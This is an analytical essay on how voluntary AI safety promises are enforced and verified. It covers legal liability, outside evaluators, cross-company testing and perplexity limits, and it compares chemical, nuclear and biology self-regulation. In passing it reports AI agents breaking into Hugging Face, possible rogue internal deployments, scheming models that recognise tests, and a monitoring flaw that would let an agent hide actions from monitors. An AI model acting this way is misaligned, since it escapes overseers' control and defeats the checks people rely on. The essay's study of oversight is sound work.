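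Ratings give journalists, staff and campaigners something to cite. An analysis of an older index of technology companies, which Wang and colleagues discuss, found that it gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He is again an interested party, but outsiders can see that companies began to answer the survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Five of nine took part in 2026. Companies also weakened their promises to pause over the same period, so the ratings seem to affect what companies disclose more than what they are willing to give up.

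### Misleading statements and the law

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks liability under American law if it misled consumers or investors about something that mattered to their decisions. A developer that intended to pause and later changed its policy publicly has probably misled nobody. One that advertised safeguards it did not have would face a much greater legal risk.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broad authority over deceptive practices (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also asked for some of their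 marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That material would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

The inquiry has made enforcement of the existing law more likely. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it had found any violation. For a first deception, it usually obtains an order to stop, and fines become likely only if the company breaks that order. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for breaking an earlier order.

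States and private groups have gone to court without waiting for the FTC. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. As Moran describes it, that case is about the danger of the models, so its outcome may not settle whether a company must honour its safety promises.

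Anthropic's listing in November more directly increased its risk of being sued. Private investors could already sue for fraud, but people who bought shares in the offering can now also sue over an important false statement in the prospectus, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Later statements also carry a risk of lawsuits, because a public company has many shareholders and their losses can be measured from its daily share price.

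Amodei made a new promise on the day of the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He said "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control, and that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. A court might well treat this as too general for an investor to rely on. A shareholder who sued over it would probably need evidence, such as internal messages, that Anthropic released a model while its leaders lacked the confidence he described.

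The prospectus makes such a case harder, because investors who read it cannot easily claim that the company hid the danger. Its 93 pages on risks include the possibility that models develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. thezvi also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not pace its development alone, which is hard to reconcile with an unconditional promise from its chief executive a few weeks later.

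A deeper problem with using shareholder suits to enforce safety promises is that they compensate people for losses on their shares. A breach that speeds up a launch and raises the share price therefore gives shareholders nothing to sue over. They may have a claim later if the model causes an accident and the price falls, but by then the harm has happened.

### The penalties beside the gain from speed

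Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of what an earlier release could be worth. Its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or nearly 14% a month. If the whole business had been one month behind on that path, third-quarter revenue would have been about $2 billion lower. This probably overstates the cost of releasing one model a month late, because growth also depends on sales staff, computing capacity and older products. The figure is also revenue, not profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. But it leaves out what a rival would gain in the meantime.

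| Possible penalty | What would match $2 billion in one quarter |
|---|---|
| Staff | The loss of 20 researchers worth $100 million each |
| Customers | The loss of two or three of the five largest, if they are of similar size |
| Investors | A fall of less than 0.2% in the company's value at the offer price |
| Regulators | A fine of 40% of Facebook's in 2019 |

Karpf says rivals offer some top engineers nine-figure pay, and the figure for researchers is at the low end of that range. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares that staff and others may still receive.

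No company is known to have lost customers, fallen in value or been fined because of any of the four breaches. OpenAI did lose two senior researchers around the time its computing pledge came to light, and if a group of leading scientists resigned together, it could plausibly set a developer back by more than a month. Investors could impose the largest penalty with the least effort, but so far they have shown more interest in growth than in punishing broken promises. A fine would have to be very large to matter to a company that held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

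All these penalties are weaker still because a broken promise may go undetected. Outsiders caught Google and xAI because each had promised a document that anyone could see was missing. They learned that OpenAI had broken its computing pledge only because people with inside knowledge talked to a reporter, ten months after the company made the pledge.

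## How outsiders and rivals can check compliance

Penalties depend on someone checking what developers do. Even without penalties, checking can reassure a developer that is willing to be cautious if its rivals are too.

A check has to be fairly reliable to reassure a rival. The company in the earlier example was 40% sure that its rival was being careful and needed to be 60% sure. An inspector's clearance would make it sure enough only if the inspector would catch a racing company at least 56% of the time, assuming the inspector never faults a careful one. If the inspector wrongly faults one careful company in ten, it would have to catch a racing company at least 60% of the time.

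Punishing a breach and reassuring a rival also require different evidence. To punish a breach, outsiders need details they can publish and defend. For a rival seeking reassurance, the inspector's verdict can be enough without the details, provided it trusts the inspector. A report that only the inspected company reads serves neither purpose, though it may help the company fix its models.

### What outsiders can see

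Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, test how the model responds and read what the company publishes, but they can't see when a training run starts, what staff do with an unreleased model or how many days the testers had. For example, a company that followed Anthropic's 14-day rule would look the same from outside as one that broke it on the third day.

This hidden activity matters more now that developers use their models to build the next ones, because a company can benefit from a model for months without releasing it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models just before public release is an inadequate way to manage the risk, because they can be dangerous before then.

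The table lists the main ways of checking, who pays for them and how a developer could game them.

| Method | Who pays | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk reports | The developer; donors fund METR's reviews | Leave out or redact unfavourable evidence |
| Outside testing before release | Governments or donors, for the testers described here | Adjust the model until it passes tests the developer knows |
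| Audits | Usually the audited company | Choose a lenient auditor or a narrow scope |
| Testing each other's models | Each developer | Agree, perhaps tacitly, to go easy on each other |
| Incident reports | The developer | Monitor less, or define incidents narrowly |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer or donors | Keep evaluators away from certain staff and records |

### Reports, tests and audits

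A risk report sets out a developer's argument that the danger from its models is acceptable. Anthropic publishes such reports and lets METR review parts of them. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the full text and judged whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. A reviewer can also influence what the company publishes. After examining the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review.

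These reviews take time. METR published that one on 8 May, and its two reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. The leading developers are often only a few months apart, so by the time a rival learns how careful the company was, the order of the race may have changed.

A report on one company can't show whether its competitors are equally careful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the same assessor access to non-public information. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside the company's control, but could not have made them hard to stop. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

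Outsiders can examine a model directly by testing it before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a US government institute test their new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. Testers in a hurry might have stopped at their first conclusion, which is a good reason to worry when developers shorten their tests.

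A model that passes a safety test may still behave differently in use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the setting in which it took place. Models can also learn to recognise a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training cut the o3 model's covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in tests the company developed with the evaluator Apollo Research. It cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested might have distorted the results.

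An audit is the most direct check on compliance because it compares a company's conduct with a set of requirements. But frontier developers share few precise requirements. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic wrote the "strong argument" its policy calls for and that the right people approved it, but could not easily judge whether OpenAI's argument is equally strong.

### Developers testing each other's models

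In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI called this a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models, to test how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did at least as well overall as its own models on alignment, which means behaving as people intend. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially about misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models generally prioritized conflicting instructions correctly but did less well when users tried to talk them out of their safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

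A rival is in some ways an ideal inspector. It has the expertise, can pay its own costs, would be glad to find a fault, and doesn't have to take anyone else's word for the result. But the exercise covered only models that were already public, and each company had released a newer one by the time the results appeared. It also tested how the models behaved, which reveals little about whether either company had kept its promises on security, training or internal use, areas that a developer is unlikely to let a competitor inspect.

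Commercial disputes can threaten even this limited access. In August 2025 Anthropic cut OpenAI off from Claude, saying that before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms. OpenAI called its use of the models standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for evaluation and safety work, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*.

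### Reporting what went wrong

An incident can expose conduct that no scheduled test would have covered. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident.

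OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which draws on a Reuters investigation. The researchers said their main conclusions survived.

The number of incidents is a poor guide to which developer is more careful. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Without comparable records from other developers, it is hard to say whether 80 is a sign of bad control or good record-keeping. If outsiders penalised the count alone, a developer could lower it by monitoring less. AI systems might also start to hide evidence of their own misbehaviour, which is why METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect their monitoring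 tools as critical security infrastructure.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

Embedded evaluators could see much of what these methods miss. Citing bank supervision as a precedent, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models. He called this the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable, and asked governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors.

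On 12 September, Altman promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also supported the evaluators' freedom to publish. Amodei said they should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI wanted them to have "editorial independence".

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks.

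Anthropic gave details a week later in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff had received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

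METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access to Anthropic. Evaluators in a middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR said its report would openly describe the limits of its work. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff.

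On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These agreements have tighter terms, as a comparison using two of them shows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with a second assessment intended for early 2027 |
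| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Contact with staff | Open, outside the protected categories | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others | Approved researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

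METR's work at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

### Whether the access matches the pledges

Many AI safety researchers say OpenAI's programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved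 list.

The choice of topics is a more serious limitation for a shared standard. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Apollo could find that OpenAI's models behave well and still be unable to report whether the company skipped a required test. thezvi still welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

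The rules on conversations with employees also matter because employees know where the problems are. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if that fear were unfounded, evaluators would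 lose useful information.

Anthropic's arrangement is much closer to its pledge, but it is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

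Another weakness of the banking comparison is that METR has no regulatory authority over Anthropic. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. They can keep most of their findings confidential because the regulator can act on those findings. METR's influence instead depends largely on what it can publish.

In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test how well the company monitored its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two found several weaknesses, one of which would have let an agent hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a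 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with redactions that the researchers were not allowed to disclose. The pilot probably made OpenAI safer, but it gave Anthropic or Google little information they could rely on.

### Trade secrets and who pays the evaluators

Developers have reason to limit what evaluators see, because someone who has worked inside one company could carry valuable methods to another. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

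The same facts can be both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. Suppose a developer adopts a design that makes a model faster but also makes its reasoning harder to monitor. An evaluator would want to know about it, yet Anthropic keeps model architecture off limits even to METR. A shared standard also requires evaluators to compare companies, which would be harder if they were banned from working at more than one.

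Evaluators' income can also compromise them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That appears to conflict with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators of frontier models be economically and operationally independent of the company. Evaluators published an open letter arguing that they should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

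Enron is the standard warning about conflicts of interest. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list subtler conflicts, such as evaluators who own shares in a developer or hope to work for it later. As a better model, they point to German entrepreneurs who founded a joint association to inspect their steam boilers after an explosion in 1865. If AI developers set up a joint evaluator in the same way, it would depend less on any one of them.

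METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing tokens from developers, according to METR's *Featured Research*. By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in donation commitments in six months. But it still depends on developers for access. A developer that dislikes a review can decline to invite METR back, and as long as the arrangement is voluntary, METR can do little except tell the public.

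### Perplexity as a shared measure

Even a trusted evaluator can't tell rivals that a model is below an agreed limit unless the companies measure capability the same way. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens in a text, and lower perplexity is better. For example, suppose a text has two tokens, and model A gives the correct first token a probability of 1/2 and the correct second token 1/8. It then gives the whole text a probability of 1/16. The geometric mean is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent, on average, to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. Model B gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity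 is 2.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity without stating the base, so the last two columns assume natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

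Pachocki wants developers to stay within a first agreed limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be developing a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has proposed no figure or date for the limit.

As mentioned earlier, perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies and miss gains from reasoning. He also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, near which small improvements could bring large leaps in ability.

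Comparing perplexities is hard partly because developers use different test texts and training data. Differences in how they divide text into tokens can also distort the comparison. Suppose another developer's model C splits the same text into four tokens and also gives the whole text a probability of 1/16. Its perplexity is then the fourth root of 16, or 2, which is half that of model A, although the two models predict the text equally well. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per token would solve the token problem, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on. An independent evaluator could keep such a text secret and run the test inside each company.

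Perplexity's omission of reasoning is harder to fix. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress, and a developer close to such a limit could keep advancing in the same way.

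OpenAI also acknowledges that publishing its scores shows competitors more clearly where it stands. In some of the race models, this knowledge leads close rivals to cut their precautions. An evaluator could reduce that danger by reporting only whether each company had stayed within the agreed limit.

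## What voluntary standards achieved in other industries

The oldest joint promise by AI developers was made in 2023, too recently to show whether such promises prevent accidents. Other industries have had voluntary standards for decades. The chemical industry's standard is the best documented, because American law requires most sizeable plants to report their toxic emissions every year, so researchers can compare companies that adopted the standard with those that did not.

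### A standard on which companies graded themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that few Americans distinguished one chemical company from another, and that the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they arise in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Comparing industries with codes to those without would therefore make codes look bad, so the better studies compare companies within one industry.

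Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required each company to reduce its waste continually but let it choose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a plan to save office paper could have met this requirement. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

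King and Lenox examined data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They also compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Companies were more likely to join if they were large, were well known, or polluted more than others in the same line of business. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at the same pace. Non-members may have sped up because campaigners turned their attention to them.

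### Separating the standard from the companies that join it

A difference between members and non-members may have existed before anyone joined. If cleaner companies join, the standard gets credit for habits they already had. If dirtier companies join, the standard looks less effective than it is. They may join to hide among cleaner members, or to be able to tell a court after an accident that they followed accepted practice.

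King and Lenox tried to remove this effect by comparing each company with itself over time, which cancels out any constant difference between companies. In that comparison, the members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. But the number of members grew only from 130 to 160 during the study, so the result depends on the few companies that joined late or left early and is weak evidence about the founding members, which made up most of the programme.

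Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that were unrelated to the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana is then more likely to belong to a member, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Differences in pollution that arise this way are more likely to reflect the effect of the programme itself.

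The method assumes that Dow doesn't take cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana. If it did, the estimated effect of membership would include an improvement that membership didn't cause. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used a second set of factors that influence joining, including whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" examined Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's voluntary program, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of average reductions.

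A promise to pollute less could make a company pollute more, most likely because membership reassures regulators, neighbours and campaigners, and a company under less pressure has less reason to spend money on cutting pollution. King and Lenox had suggested this explanation earlier.

### Why the same programme prevented accidents

Responsible Care did much better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and finds that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. Matching members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar measured characteristics gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

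The programme graded itself in both cases, so the difference probably lies in who suffers from a failure. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) examined 92 chemical accidents and found that the responsible company's shares lost about 1% of their expected value within five days. An employee's death cost a further 2.6%. Managers who can avoid such losses by copying another company's safety practices don't need much enforcement.

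Accidents also lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business. The average loss was about 0.3% before Bhopal and 1.1% after it, roughly what the company at fault usually lost. After Responsible Care began, the loss to other companies became negligible.

Barnett and King found that the recovery was concentrated in accidents at companies that had joined, which suggests that the programme reassured investors, although fading memories of Bhopal might explain some of the recovery. Members' shares gained no more protection than those of non-members, so the companies that paid for the programme shared its main financial benefit with companies that paid nothing.

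The recovery may also have weakened the programme, because a company has less reason to press a careless competitor to improve once that competitor's accidents no longer affect the company's share price. King and Lenox see a related danger in any standard meant to protect a reputation, because a trade association can try to improve public opinion without fixing the underlying problem.

### When outsiders began to check

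The association introduced checks slowly. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association began having companies review one another. When the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were able and willing to give the required information.

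By October 2002 the industry was answering Lenox's criticism by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). That year the association also approved outside certification for Responsible Care as a whole. From 2005 every member had to obtain a certificate and renew it every three years.

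King and Lenox had hoped for this reform, but it seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Some earlier work cites a 2013 draft of the study as evidence that certification reduced pollution, but the published result does not support that.

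The result for accidents was similar. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect. Their 2014 paper suggests that companies already had enough reason of their own to prevent accidents. It also found that members no longer had a significant safety advantage between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

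Certification may have had a small effect that neither study detected. But an outside check can't be much stricter than the standard it applies, and these certifiers were checking management practices under codes that set no limit on emissions. A company could have every required procedure in place and still emit as much as before.

Expelling rule-breakers may affect which companies join a voluntary programme more than certification does. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 American companies. At least one programme tended to attract more polluting companies, and another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting the more polluting companies had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Expulsion is a plausible explanation for the difference, but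 four programmes are too few to confirm it.

### ISO 14001 and the reputation of a club

Certification has a better record under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management from 1996. It, too, sets no limits on pollution. A site must set environmental goals, commit to obeying the law, train its staff and correct its failures, and an outside auditor decides whether to certify it.

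The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash explain the appeal of such a certificate by comparing voluntary programmes to clubs. An industry's good name benefits all its companies, including those that do nothing to earn it. But if customers and regulators think well of certified sites, only certificate holders gain from that reputation, and adding another holder doesn't use up the benefit.

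Suppose that complying with a standard costs a company 10 and improves its industry's reputation, which benefits the industry as a whole by 60. In an industry of twenty equal companies, each gets back 3 from its own compliance, so none complies. A company with a third of the industry gets back 20 and complies even if nobody else does. If a certificate is worth another 8 to its holder, each of the twenty equal companies gets back 11 and complies as well.

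The small company would do even better if it could get the certificate without complying, because it would gain 8 at almost no cost. If many members did this, the certificate would lose its value, so a club has to check its members as well as attract them. Potoski and Prakash distinguish clubs that audit their members, publish the results and punish violations from clubs that do only some of these things. They rank ISO 14001 among the weakest because it requires audits but not publication of the results.

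Even so, certification seems to have helped. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with air pollution law. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more. To account for differences between facilities that joined and those that didn't, they controlled for each facility's past record and modelled its decision to join together with its later performance. This method allows for some unobserved differences, but it relies on assumptions about them.

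The benefit may also have faded as more companies joined. Li and colleagues cite a study by Michael Toffel in which ISO 14001 improved the environmental performance of early adopters more than that of later ones. The first companies to seek certification may have been the most serious about using the standard.

The club theory fits Responsible Care less well, because its members gained no extra protection when another company had an accident. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* follows the chemical industry for ten years and concludes that companies took part to preserve a programme that helped the whole industry. They resemble the company with a third of the market in the invented example. King and Lenox give the real example of Du Pont, which was so large and so closely identified with chemicals that it could gain from improving the industry's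 reputation even when others contributed nothing.

### Nuclear operators as each other's hostages

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its founding chairman, quoted by Barnett and King, said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees took the title of his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from him. A second accident anywhere in the country could have turned the public against every plant. Operators also had a financial stake in each other's safety, because federal law makes them share any accident costs that exceed the responsible operator's own insurance.

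INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other operators, who spend around two weeks watching people work and looking for weaknesses. INPO then grades the plant and shows the grades to the operators' chief executives at a yearly meeting, but not to the public. The head of a badly run plant therefore has to sit among people whose businesses that plant endangers. The operators' mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

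INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, call the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of an operator, and that in one case the commission inspected the plant and shut it down.

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO needed that support. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then put its case to the company's directors while the closed plant was losing money every day, and the chairman and president both left in 1988.

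Safety improved greatly in these years. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Rees relied on interviews and documents, and every operator joined at about the same time, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in a draft that standards in other industries with only a few companies have the same problem. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators earned more when their reactors ran without interruption.

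INPO's inspections also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission hadn't noticed the damage while it was growing either.

Unlike chemical companies, most nuclear operators did not compete with each other. They sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by the state, so they lost nothing when another operator's plant became safer or more efficient. King and Lenox think this lack of competition, the small number of operators and the regulator's power all helped INPO succeed.

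### A pause in biology, and a standard that costs money

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. The moratorium had no inspectors or penalties, but no laboratory is known to have broken it.

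The pause lasted only until February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The pause was easier to keep because everyone knew when it would be reviewed. Biologists also had little to gain by cheating, since they could get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, which would have revealed the breach. Researchers had a personal reason to comply as well, because they were the people most likely to catch a dangerous microbe.

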